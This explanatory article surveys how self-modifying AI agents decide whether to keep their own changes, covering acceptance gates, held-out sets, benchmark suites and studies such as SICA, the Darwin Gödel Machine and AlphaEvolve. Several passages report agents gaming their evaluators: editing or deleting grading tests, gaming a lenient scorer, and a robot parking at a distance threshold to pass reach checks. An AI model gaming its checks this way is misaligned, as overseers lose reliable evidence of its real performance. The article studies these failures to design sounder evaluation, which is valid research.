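# How Self-Modifying AI Agents Judge Their Own Changes: Fixed Metrics, Benchmarks, Tournaments and Expert Review

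## How a self-modifying agent keeps or rejects a change

A self-modifying AI agent is an AI system that changes its own code, prompts, tools, strategy or weights and then runs in the changed form. Most such agents today consist of a language model and a harness, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model that let it open files, run commands and look things up. After each change, something has to decide whether the new version is better. Small gains can add up over many rounds without a programmer if those decisions are mostly right, but wrong decisions can make the agent worse while its reported score climbs. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably speeds up.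 They count independent validation among the central constraints.

### One round of the loop

Take an agent that fixes software bugs. It receives a bug report and a program's source code, edits the code and hands in a patch. The version now in use is the incumbent. A round begins when the improver, the part of the system that proposes and writes changes, reads the records of past attempts and writes a modification. It might add a step in which the agent runs the program's existing tests before handing in a patch. Often the improver is the agent itself, set to work on its own source code. The modified version is the candidate. It runs on some set of bugs, an evaluator reports how it did, and an acceptance rule turns that report into a decision. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, write the step as

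Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ⊕ c if the rule validates the change c, and Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ otherwise,

where Aₖ is the agent at round k and Aₖ ⊕ c is the same agent with the change built in. Whichever version comes out of this starts the next round.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, ran such a loop on an agent much like the one above. They tested each version on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified (a collection of real bug reports, with tests that check the fix), 50 programming puzzles, and two sets of exercises in editing files and finding definitions. Each version received a utility figure, based half on its score and a quarter each on its cost and running time. The best version so far then wrote the next one. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000 in model usage. The share of the 50 bugs fixed rose unevenly from 17% to 53%. It was 38% at round 4, 27% at round 8, 47% at round 9, 27%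 again at round 13 and 53% at round 14. A weak version stays in the archive of earlier versions but does not write the next one.

Other loops have a stricter gate. In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), a research agent's changes must pass a program that the agent cannot edit. The program first checks that the candidate alters only permitted files, and no more than 12 of them. It then grades the candidate on two groups of tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. It accepts the candidate only if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the cost stays within 1.5 times the incumbent's. A gain above 0.3 goes to a human for review, presumably because a jump that large more often comes from a broken test than from a real improvement. The rule does not require a gain. A candidate that is 0.02 worse on both groups can pass, and if each comparison is with the latest version, ten such candidates in a row could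 lower both scores by 0.2 without a rejection. Ganesan provides little evidence of how the gate behaves in use. The agent made one gated attempt to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the gate rejected it on cost.

A self-modifying agent probably rejects most of its changes if its acceptance rule is at all strict. The loop in *Veritas* (2026), which works on a harness for writing automatic checkers, ran for 32 rounds. On the reported benchmarks, it kept two changes, from rounds 3 and 4.

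### What the score measures and what it is supposed to measure

Suppose the developers of the bug-fixing agent collect 100 bugs, mostly from user complaints. The current version fixes 20 of them. The modified version fixes 15 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, so it scores 31 against 20. Most acceptance rules would keep it.

Those 100 bugs are the selection set, the tasks whose results are used to decide which changes to keep. The developers care about the agent's true performance, which is its average score over every task it is meant to do, in this case all the bugs users will ever bring. Cai and colleagues define it in two steps, first averaging over repeated runs on one task, because a language model can answer differently each time, and then averaging over the whole distribution of user tasks. Nobody can measure true performance directly, so a finite test can only estimate it.

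Now suppose the incumbent fixes half of all users' bugs. If the candidate does as well on each kind of bug as it did in the test, it repairs a fifth of the failing half, which adds 10 percentage points, and breaks a quarter of the working half, which subtracts 12.5. Its true performance is 47.5%, down from 50%. Keeping it is a false acceptance, because the change does not raise true performance. In the general form given by Cai and colleagues, the total change equals the failure rate times the average change on tasks that used to fail, plus the success rate times the average change on tasks that used to succeed. Improvers work from records of failure, so they can easily end up with a selection set that captures the first term but misses most of the second. Luck on a small test can also cause false acceptances, and statistical acceptance rules exist to limit that risk.

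The developers could have caught the mistake with a held-out set, a second collection of bugs used only to check the outcome, not to make any choices during the run. Ganesan calls one of the two groups of tasks in the gate "held-out", but that group's scores help decide which changes survive, so by this definition both groups belong to the selection set.

### What can change, and what later versions inherit

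Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide an agent into its language model's weights and everything around them, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic. For the bug-fixing agent, a prompt change might add an instruction to reproduce the bug before editing the code. A new tool might search the source files. A code change might make the harness retry a failed command, and a strategy change might have the agent write three patches and pick one. Changing the weights means training the model further. Ren and colleagues point out that a developer can easily revert a bad prompt, but a regression in the weights is very hard to trace. They recommend leaving the weights alone until a new behaviour has proved stable.

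An agent might also alter the criterion that judges it. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) treats this as the fourth and deepest regime of self-modification. If the bug-fixing agent can edit its own grading tests, a higher score is no longer evidence that it fixes bugs better. Ganesan's design therefore keeps the scorers in the part of the system the agent cannot edit.

When a self-modifying agent wrongly accepts a change, the fault becomes part of the baseline for judging later changes. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) examines one such fault, a guard against a failure that never happened. One acceptance rule required a change to raise a score for suppressed failures. When the useless guard was offered alone on tasks without failures, it did not raise the score and the rule rejected it. When the guard was bundled with a real fix on tasks that did contain failures, the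 bundle scored higher, so the guard was accepted, and no later round removed it. A second rule gave credit for a guard only if the improver cited an actual failure that the guard prevents. Under that rule, the count of invented guards was 0 out of 60, and real fixes were still accepted 60 times out of 60. This kind of inherited error is therefore avoidable, at least where a reliable check can confirm that the cited failure was real.

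The accepted version may also write the next change or produce the records that the improver uses. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) includes this feedback in its formal description of the loop. For example, a bug-fixing agent that shortens its logs to save money might get the same score but leave its successor with less to learn from.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that losses can accumulate even when every acceptance is correct by the measured score. In an example with ten tasks and a time limit, the first version solves all ten, but too slowly, so it scores 0. The second solves one quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, so it scores 1 but can solve only nine tasks. Each further version makes the same trade. After five rounds, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve at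 any speed has fallen from 10 to 5. This is a mathematical construction that Moser and colleagues do not claim to have observed in a real run, but it does not depend on cheating or luck. They suggest occasionally re-testing with a larger time limit, which would reveal the lost slow solutions.

### Proof instead of testing: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that would rule out false acceptance by rewriting itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

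The machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms about the hardware, the costs and rewards of actions, whatever is known of the environment, the machine's own initial code, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards still to come. The searcher produces pairs, each made of a possible rewrite and a proof, until it has proved a theorem of this form:

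utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of keeping the present code and searching on.

Then the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything in the software, the proof searcher included.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the expected utility of keeping the present code, includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not accept the first small gain if waiting has higher expected utility. The left-hand side also includes the effects of future rewrites. A change that helps today but makes later self-changes worse has a lower expected utility, and the proof has to account for that. This requirement covers the whole problem of inherited error. It also covers changes to the goal, since the machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better by the standard of the present one. All of this holds provided that the axioms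 are consistent and, for practical purposes, true.

The machine ignores every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber notes that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and that a machine with limited time and memory will miss many that do. Moser and colleagues show that, in their model of agents as programs, any fixed proof-checking gate misses infinitely many real improvements. They also show that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept all real improvements and refuse everything else. Their argument uses a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. This is a worst-case result about programs that may run without limit. With a time limit and a fixed number of candidates, a gate can be perfect, but only as measured by the time-limited score.

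For real agents, the obstacle comes much earlier. Proving that running the tests first helps the bug-fixing agent would require axioms that describe how its language model reacts to the test output and which bugs users will report, and nobody has such axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, where a testing tool tuned to one setup may confuse a coding agent in another, even though adding a tool seems obviously helpful. They conclude that such proofs are impossible in practice and use a score on coding benchmarks instead.

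Schmidhuber and colleagues had already used testing in the 1990s, in what they called the success-story algorithm. A learner modified its own behaviour freely and, at certain checkpoints, undid the modifications that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. Schmidhuber considers the algorithm much weaker in theory than the Gödel machine because it measures whether a change is useful without proving it. But it did run on actual computers and solved a complex task.

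### Four kinds of evaluator

When an agent tests a change instead of proving that it is an improvement, the quality of its decision depends on the test. Each of the four main kinds of evaluator can be applied to the candidate that runs tests before submitting a patch. The figures in this example are invented.

A single fixed metric is one number, computed by the same formula in every round. For the bug-fixing agent, it could be the share of one program's automatic tests that pass after the agent has worked on it, say 94% with the incumbent and 96% with the candidate. The metric takes minutes to compute, but an agent could also raise the share by deleting the failing tests.

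A benchmark suite tests the candidate on many separate tasks, each with its own check, and the evaluator combines the results. On a suite of 200 bugs from a dozen programs, the current version might fix 96 and the candidate 104. The suite also records which bugs each version fixed, so the developers can see whether the candidate fixed more than eight new bugs but failed on some that the current version fixed.

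A tournament compares versions of an agent directly, without an absolute score. For example, the current version and a candidate might each try to fix the same bug, with a referee picking the better patch, and the candidate might win 58 of 100 such pairings. A rating system such as Elo, which estimates a player's strength from wins and losses against other rated players, can turn many such results into a ranking. The ranking depends on which versions took part. Ren and colleagues warn that in games, results against a fixed set of opponents can be misleading, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A.

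In expert review, a person with the relevant skill reads the work. An engineer might notice that the candidate's patches pass the tests by making an exception for the tested input, without fixing the cause of the bug. This reliance on people goes back at least to EURISKO, Lenat's program of the early 1980s, which rewrote its own rules of thumb. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, can replace the engineer at a lower cost, but it has its own biases, which an agent under selection may come to exploit.

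### Four yardsticks

Reliability is how often the evaluator leads to the right decision. False acceptances and rejections of good candidates both reduce it. A gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, as Moser and colleagues note, but it is useless because it also rejects every good candidate.

Judging a change takes money, computing power, waiting time and hours of human attention. The run by Robeyns and colleagues cost roughly $470 a round for a fairly small set of tests.

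Exposure to gaming is how easily the agent can raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Ganesan reports four occasions on which agents gamed a lenient scorer, usually within a single iteration.

An evaluator leaves room for open-ended improvement if it can still distinguish better versions of the agent from worse ones after the agent has become much stronger or started doing things its designers did not plan for. Once an agent fixes all 200 bugs in the suite, even a better version will get the same score.

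## Scoring a change with a single fixed metric

Some goals are already numerical, such as multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) using as few ordinary multiplications as possible. The best general method known since 1969 needed 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic score determines which rewrites to build on. The system found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The evaluator runs the candidate program, rounds the entries of the result to whole or half numbers to rule out numerical error, and counts the multiplications.

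One number suffices here because the computer can calculate the goal itself. The check is also quick enough to repeat on every candidate, and the count covers nearly everything a mathematician cares about, though an engineer would also want to know how fast the method runs on a real chip. A single number works less well for the bug-fixing agent. A computer can count passing tests, but attempting each realistic bug costs money and takes minutes, the result varies between runs, and no test measures whether another engineer can read the patch. Ren and colleagues describe metric-based scoring as objective but limited to tasks with formal success criteria. Developers of most agents have to decide how much of what they care about to include in the number.

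### A formula for score, money and time

Robeyns and colleagues folded in three things. Their Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, earns a utility of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s)),

where the score runs from 0 to 1. The system stops the agent after 300 seconds on a task and then halves the utility, so unfinished work still earns partial credit.

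With these weights, saving a dollar per task adds 0.025 to the utility, the same as raising the score by 5 percentage points, and saving a minute per task has the same effect as raising it by 10. The table applies the formula to the averages that Robeyns and colleagues published for six of their sixteen versions. It uses the plain mean of the four benchmark scores and leaves out the timeout penalty, since averages do not show how many tasks ran out of time. The utilities in the actual run will therefore have differed somewhat.

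| Version | Mean score | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per task | Time per task | Utility, weights 0.5/0.25/0.25 | Utility, weights 0.9/0.05/0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.503 | 22% | $1.84 | 126.9 s | 0.600 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 38% | $2.70 | 148.3 s | 0.573 | 0.537 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 46% | $1.77 | 107.0 s | 0.667 | 0.613 |
| 12 | 0.593 | 44% | $1.58 | 103.9 s | 0.670 | 0.608 |
| 14 | 0.620 | 53% | $2.20 | 117.1 s | 0.657 | 0.627 |
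| 15 | 0.633 | 51% | $1.70 | 114.5 s | 0.678 | 0.642 |

Version 14 produced the best-known result, the rise from 17% to 53% of bugs fixed, but under the formula it ranks below version 12, which fixed 44%. Version 12's mean score is 2.75 points lower, but it saves 62 cents a task, worth 3.1 points, and 13 seconds, worth 2.2. If the score's weight rises to 0.9, version 14 wins by 0.627 to 0.608. If cost and time share the remaining weight equally, the order flips when the score's weight is about 0.66. Versions 3 and 4 show the same reversal, which could have changed the course of the run. Version 4 fixed far more bugs, but version 3 ranks higher under the original weights and, as the best version so far, would write version 5.

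Either ranking is defensible, since someone who runs the agent a million times a month may well prefer version 12. But the formula can also score an agent that gives up above one that solves tasks, which probably nobody wants. An agent that gave up immediately on every task would cost almost nothing, take almost no time and earn a utility just under 0.5, while one that solved half its tasks at $5 and 200 seconds per task would earn 0.46. In SICA's run, a version that gave up could not have overtaken the first version, which already scored about 0.59, but it could have in a run that started from a slow, expensive agent.

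The five-minute limit per task also affects what the 53% means. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the limit probably kept the early scores below what the underlying language model could do, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost. The first version could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, and the agent soon wrote itself tools that change selected lines. The rise therefore measures how much better the agent became at fixing bugs within five minutes. With an hour per bug, the first version would probably have scored higher and the rise would have been smaller.

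### An evaluation function written by the user

AlphaEvolve leaves the scoring formula to its user. It mostly rewrites programs that the user supplies rather than its own code, although one of its results sped up the training of the language model it runs on. The scoring problem is the same in either case, and Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, part of a guide for AlphaEvolve's customers, mentions tuning agent harnesses as a use. The user marks the parts of the program that may change and writes a function that gives each candidate one or more scores, where higher is better. In a search for the largest graph with some property, for instance, the function runs the candidate, checks that the graph it produces has the property, and returns the graph's size.

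Other functions train and test a whole machine-learning model. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on any new candidate. To reject poor candidates sooner, the user can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that a candidate reaches the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. Suppose 100 candidates take a one-minute test, 40 pass and take a one-hour test, and 5 of those pass and take the full 100-hour test. The total is about 540 hours, instead of the 10,000 needed to give every candidate the full test. However, a candidate that is mediocre on easy cases and excellent on hard ones never reaches the hard ones.

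Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides evaluation into three successive gates. The first checks that the program is well-formed and safe to run, and a program that fails gets a huge negative score and no further evaluation. The second runs correctness tests and reports the share passed. The third measures performance, such as speed or memory use. The evaluator returns one overall score for the search to maximise, along with the sub-scores and error logs, which the language model can read when it writes the next change.

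If the metric is the share of tests passed, a program with 4 correct answers out of 5 scores 0.8 instead of failing. This helps a search, because the program may be one edit away from correct. But a partial score is a poor reason to put a program into use, and a self-modifying agent runs its accepted version straight away. Partial credit is therefore safer for choosing which candidate to develop further than for choosing which one to run.

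Coarse scores cause a related difficulty. If a game-playing program's score is the number of matches it wins, many candidates tie and the search cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* suggests adding a small term for points:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w below 1.

With a weight of w = 0.9 on the share of points, a candidate that wins 6 matches with 55% of the points scores 6.50, and one that wins 7 with 30% scores 7.27, so the one with more wins ranks higher. At w = 5 they score 8.75 and 8.50, and the search favours the candidate with fewer wins but a larger share of the points. Novikov and colleagues used a similar refinement for matrices, where the evaluator also returned the number of random starting points that led to the lowest count.

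### Weights, limits and the versions no other beats

A weighted sum lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on any other. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that a search may improve one easily raised sub-score and neglect the rest, and says users will probably need two or three trial runs to set the weights. A measure without an upper bound will outweigh one that cannot exceed 1, so Google Cloud recommends dividing each measure by its starting value before adding them up.

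With a hard limit, a better result on one measure cannot make up for missing the limit on another. If SICA's developers had required an average time below 110 seconds and then taken the best score, version 10 would have won. Version 15 scores higher and costs less, but its average time is 4.5 seconds over the limit. The cost ceiling in Ganesan's gate works the same way. Hard limits make sense for harms that no improvement elsewhere would justify, such as deleting a user's files. For speed, the exact cut-off is usually arbitrary.

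Limits also give a search little guidance, because a candidate that barely fails looks the same as one that fails badly. Google Cloud therefore prefers penalties that grow with the size of the violation, even for constraints that are strict in practice. But if the penalty is too small, a candidate that violates the constraint can still get the best score. A developer could use the penalty while searching, then apply the strict limit before accepting a version.

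Another option is to postpone the choice and discard a version only if some other version is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining versions form the Pareto frontier. When SICA's sixteen versions are compared on mean score, cost and time, only versions 10, 12 and 15 remain. Version 14 drops out because version 15 is better on all three measures.

No choice of weights in SICA's formula would have made version 10 the winner. Any weight on speed large enough to put it ahead of version 15 would put version 12 ahead of both. The margins are small enough to be chance, but in general a weighted sum can pass over a balanced version whatever the weights, even when a reasonable limit would select it.

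The frontier still leaves the user to choose which version to run, and it grows quickly with the number of measures. If the four benchmarks count separately, nine of the sixteen versions remain, including version 14 with its 53%. The frontier is more useful as a source of versions to modify further. AlphaEvolve's database keeps the best program on each metric and tracks the frontier across them. Novikov and colleagues find that pursuing several metrics often improves the result even on the one the user cares about. They tentatively suggest that programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples to build on.

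### How a metric misleads without any cheating

An agent may learn to exploit its metric deliberately, but a metric can also mislead without any exploitation, for example when scores are already near the maximum. On SICA's file-editing benchmark, the first version scored 0.82 and version 6 scored 0.96, which left later versions almost nothing to gain.

A score can also stay flat because the agent's changes have little effect on its answers. Robeyns and colleagues ran a second experiment on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The agent included a reasoning model that scored 87% and 79% on the two sets by itself. The agent as a whole averaged 76%, and rounds of self-modification added little. In many runs the main agent just handed the question to the reasoning model, and changes to the harness had little influence on the answers, although there was still room to improve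 on 76%. From the flat score alone, a developer could not tell whether the test had no room left for improvement or the agent was making the wrong kind of changes.

A fixed metric misses any side effect that its formula has no term for. From version 3 to version 4, SICA's share of fixed bugs rose from 22% to 38%, while its score on programming puzzles fell from 64% to 54% and its cost rose by almost half. A metric that covered only bug fixes would have scored this change as a clear success. SICA's formula did include the losses, but it has no term for code readability or for whether the agent still works outside its usual setting. In round 9 the agent built a tool that finds definitions by parsing source code, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the tool benefited from a test set of mostly Python programs. A user who writes in another language might see none of that gain.

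A metric that measures the wrong thing is the hardest failure to notice, because the score can keep rising. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of self-improvement studies, cites a robot whose skill changes repeatedly passed their tests, although the robot never succeeded at the task they were meant for.

### The robot that kept passing its tests

Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, gave a group of language-model agents a simulated kitchen robot and let them rewrite its skills for 123 rounds over several weeks. The target task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. A proposed change first had to fix the recorded failure it was written for. It was then tested against the old version on fresh scenes and on another task that the agents rewriting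 the skills never saw. Changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the fridge task, and in the last twenty rounds it failed at the same steps every time.

One fault was in the evaluator's test for reach, which for much of the run counted a target as reachable if it was within a fixed distance of the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot exactly at that distance, and hundreds of recorded successes are within a millimetre of it. From there the arm could not grasp anything. Wang does not regard this as cheating, since the agent met the evaluator's criterion. The description of the robot that the agent received also left out the torso lift, which would have helped the robot reach the top shelf.

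Finding the top shelf went wrong in a different way. The robot's vision models could identify shelves but not which one was on top, so the agent wrote geometric rules to find the top one, eventually about three thousand lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. A fix in round 36 passed every test but stopped working once the robot began to view the fridge from other positions. The tests had measured success only from the recorded viewpoints, which the agent's rules fitted closely.

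Even real improvements had almost no effect on the whole task. When steps follow one another, Wang shows, the gain in overall success from improving one step is

(chance of reaching the step) × (gain at the step) × (chance of finishing from there).

Suppose the robot reaches the grasping step in 5% of runs and, after a good grasp, completes the remaining steps 10% of the time. A change that raises the grasp's success rate from 40% to 70% then adds 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0015 to the overall success rate, or about one more success in 670 runs. These numbers are invented, but the real robot's chances were no better. More than half of its fridge runs failed at the first step, and almost none reached the fifth. In round 118 the system accepted a better grasp that had won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the robot did not complete any task in the five remaining rounds.

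Scoring only the complete fridge task would not have helped, because every version scored zero. Wang proposes testing each skill in simulation, starting from the step where the robot needs it, though the experiment did not try this. These tests would give the improver more evidence about the later steps, but a good score on them would not show that the robot could do the whole task.

Success on the complete task was not always a reliable sign either. The robot sometimes managed an easier task, putting an object in the sink, but mostly by accident, when the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object fell in anyway. Wang's study is a single run without a control, so it cannot show how much each fault contributed. It does give an idea of the upkeep such a scoring system can need. People made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests, memory and instructions around the agent, about two for every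 skill change the system accepted.

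## Scoring a change on a benchmark suite

A benchmark suite contains many separate tasks, so a change that helps with only one kind of task has a limited effect on the overall score. The drawback is that the tasks have to be run again for every new candidate, which takes time and compute.

### Choosing the tasks and fixing the conditions

A suite can estimate true performance only if its tasks resemble the agent's real work. The developers of the bug-fixing agent could draw tasks at random from the bugs users reported in the past year, including bugs the agent already fixes, because a suite built only from the agent's failures would miss regressions. Each task needs a copy of the program from before the fix and a description that a competent engineer could work from. It also needs hidden tests, some that fail until the bug is fixed and others that already pass and must keep passing.

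The developers then divide the tasks into a selection set and a held-out set. Bugs in the same program share code and conventions, so a random division puts similar bugs in both sets. With 300 bugs from 12 programs, it is safer to use the bugs from nine programs for selection and hold out all the bugs from the other three. An agent that has only adapted to those nine programs will then gain little on the held-out bugs.

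*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. As in Ganesan's gate, the hidden tasks are used to select changes, so checking the outcome would require another set of tasks.

A candidate can also score higher because its test was easier, so the developers should fix the task list, the software versions and the limits on each attempt before the run starts. In *Live-SWE-agent*, for example, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed 250 steps and $3 per bug. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, makes task selection and any randomised tests repeatable. It often cannot make the output of a language model on another company's servers repeatable, so some variation between attempts remains.

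### The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, used such a suite inside a loop. It started from one simple coding agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing a file or overwriting all of it. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked an existing agent as a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. OpenAI's o1 model read the log of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement. The parent then wrote that improvement into its own code, producing a new agent to test.

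Testing on SWE-bench Verified had three stages. The last column gives the sampling error of the score for an agent that solves half its tasks.

| Total tasks | Which agents take them | Tasks added at this stage | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every new agent | 10 from Django | 15.8 points |
| 60 | Those that can still edit code | 25 from Django, 25 from Sphinx | 6.5 points |
| 200 | Those above 40% on the first 60 and in the archive's top two | 118 from Django, 22 from Astropy | 3.5 points |

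The system discarded any agent that failed the first stage, because an agent that cannot edit code can neither fix bugs nor modify itself. Only 51.3% of the new agents passed, and all of those entered the archive, even if they scored below their parents. The benchmark therefore mainly influenced which agents the system developed further.

Testing in stages made the run affordable. Sixty SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 in model usage, so testing all 80 new agents on 200 tasks would have cost roughly $93,000. The whole run cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks.

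The stages test a narrow range of work. SWE-bench draws on 12 Python programs, but DGM's 200 tasks come from three, and 153 of them come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The remaining 300 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, including all those from the other nine programs, could have served as a held-out set. Testing one version on all 300 would have cost about $1,750 at the same rate.

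### How much a score can vary

The sampling errors in the table come from the formula

√(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the agent's true solve rate and n is the number of tasks. At p = 0.5 and n = 60, this gives √(0.25/60) = 0.065. If the tasks are a random draw from the agent's real work, its score will land within one sampling error of the truth about two-thirds of the time, here between 43.5% and 56.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The formula cannot account for a lopsided choice of tasks, and no number of Django bugs would reveal how an agent does on astronomy software.

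Ten tasks are enough to find out whether an agent can edit a file at all, but too few to rank agents reliably. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, DGM moved an agent on to a 50-task test if it solved more than 40% of the first ten. If the tasks are equally hard and independent, an agent with a true solve rate of 50% has a 62% chance of solving at least five of the ten, and an agent with a true rate of 30% has a 15% chance. With the same threshold on 60 tasks, the chances of passing would be about 92% and 4%.

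Running each task several times averages out chance variation in the model's answers, but not chance in which tasks the developers chose. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks, and 60% of the variance in its results comes from differences in task difficulty and 40% from chance variation in the model's answers. One attempt at each of 60 tasks gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and five attempts at each reduce it to 5.3. Using the same 300 attempts on 300 different tasks reduces it to 2.9. Repeats help more when comparing two versions on the same tasks, because the differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

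Luck also affects the self-modification run as a whole, since one fortunate early change can alter everything after it. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM three times on Polyglot, and the runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These results are reassuringly stable, but they are scores on the tasks used for selection.

### What DGM achieved

DGM's best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. DGM used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024, both to solve the tasks and to write the modifications. Among open-source, human-designed agents with results reproduced by the SWE-bench team, the best scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. DGM's best agent had gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing exact strings. It also made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best one.

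On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) again wrote the modifications, but OpenAI's smaller o3-mini solved the exercises. The score on the 50 selection tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on all 225 exercises, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%, respectively.

The full set includes the 50 selection tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar exercises was probably smaller still. A score of 38% on 50 tasks means 19 solved, and 30.7% of 225 means 69. If the best agent solved the same number of selection tasks in the full test, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. Similarly, the first agent solved 25 of those 175, or 14.3%. On that assumption, the gain was 24 points on the selection tasks and about 14 on the rest. The difference probably reflects both adaptation to the selection tasks and luck, because an agent with the best score on those tasks is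 likely to have been somewhat lucky on them.

Newer models have made DGM's absolute scores look low. Xia and colleagues list a score of 70.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is a shell. Later self-modifying agents also start from higher scores. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent built on an open Qwen model rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on Polyglot. An earlier method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), reached 77.9% from the same starting agent with the same number of evaluations. DGM's result is therefore best read as evidence that a loop steered by a benchmark can greatly improve a weak harness.

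### Whether the gains carry over

An agent overfits a suite when its changes suit the suite's tasks but do little elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by running each of the two best agents on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the one evolved on Polyglot itself. It made almost all of the gain without running on any Polyglot exercises during its development. This is good evidence against narrow overfitting, at least for that agent.

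Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, nine more than the starting agent, which solved 20.0%. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 4 points, so the 4.5-point gain could easily be due to chance.

Changing the language model also gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on the same 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%, so those improvements evidently did not depend on one model. On Polyglot, however, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) replaced o3-mini, the score rose only from 32.0% to 33.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it rose from 35.6% to 36.8%. Each gain amounts to about three exercises. These small gains suggest that the changes mostly made up for o3-mini's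 difficulties with the original harness, although Zhang and colleagues take them too as a sign that the improvements generalise.

A later paper, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), found almost no transfer. The team ran DGM and HGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder collection, then froze the resulting agents and tested them on parts of the other two benchmarks. They also ran their own method, ELITE, which never tests a candidate on tasks. A language model writes seven variants of the agent, reads their code and combines the compatible ideas, and ELITE checks only that the result runs properly. The table shows averages over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

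| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (selection tasks for DGM and HGM) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM gained 26.7 points on the tasks it used for selection and none on the others. With a Qwen model, in a single run, it gained 16.7 points on Pro, 6 on Verified and none on Polyglot. The individual scores on the transfer tests are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each test had only 50 tasks, so a true gain of a few points might not show, though one near 26 points would have.

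Overfitting may be only part of the explanation. In the ELITE run the paper examines most closely, six of the first seven variants scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on Pro, although no test results had guided them. Most of the gain may come from fixing a weakness that matters on Pro but hardly anywhere else. The agent's starting score probably matters too. The original DGM began at 14.2% on Polyglot with very crude tools, and better tools help with almost any programming task. An agent that already solves 64% has fewer general improvements left to make.

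ELITE's results suggest that a loop can work without benchmark scores, though the method's inventors ran the tests. In one run, they replaced the combining step with selecting the variant that solved the most of 30 Pro tasks. This raised the final score on Pro to 91.7% but lowered it to 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. Removing the checks that the code runs properly did far more damage, leaving all three scores below the starting agent's. DGM's first stage probably prevents much of the same damage.

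### Whether a better coder is a better improver

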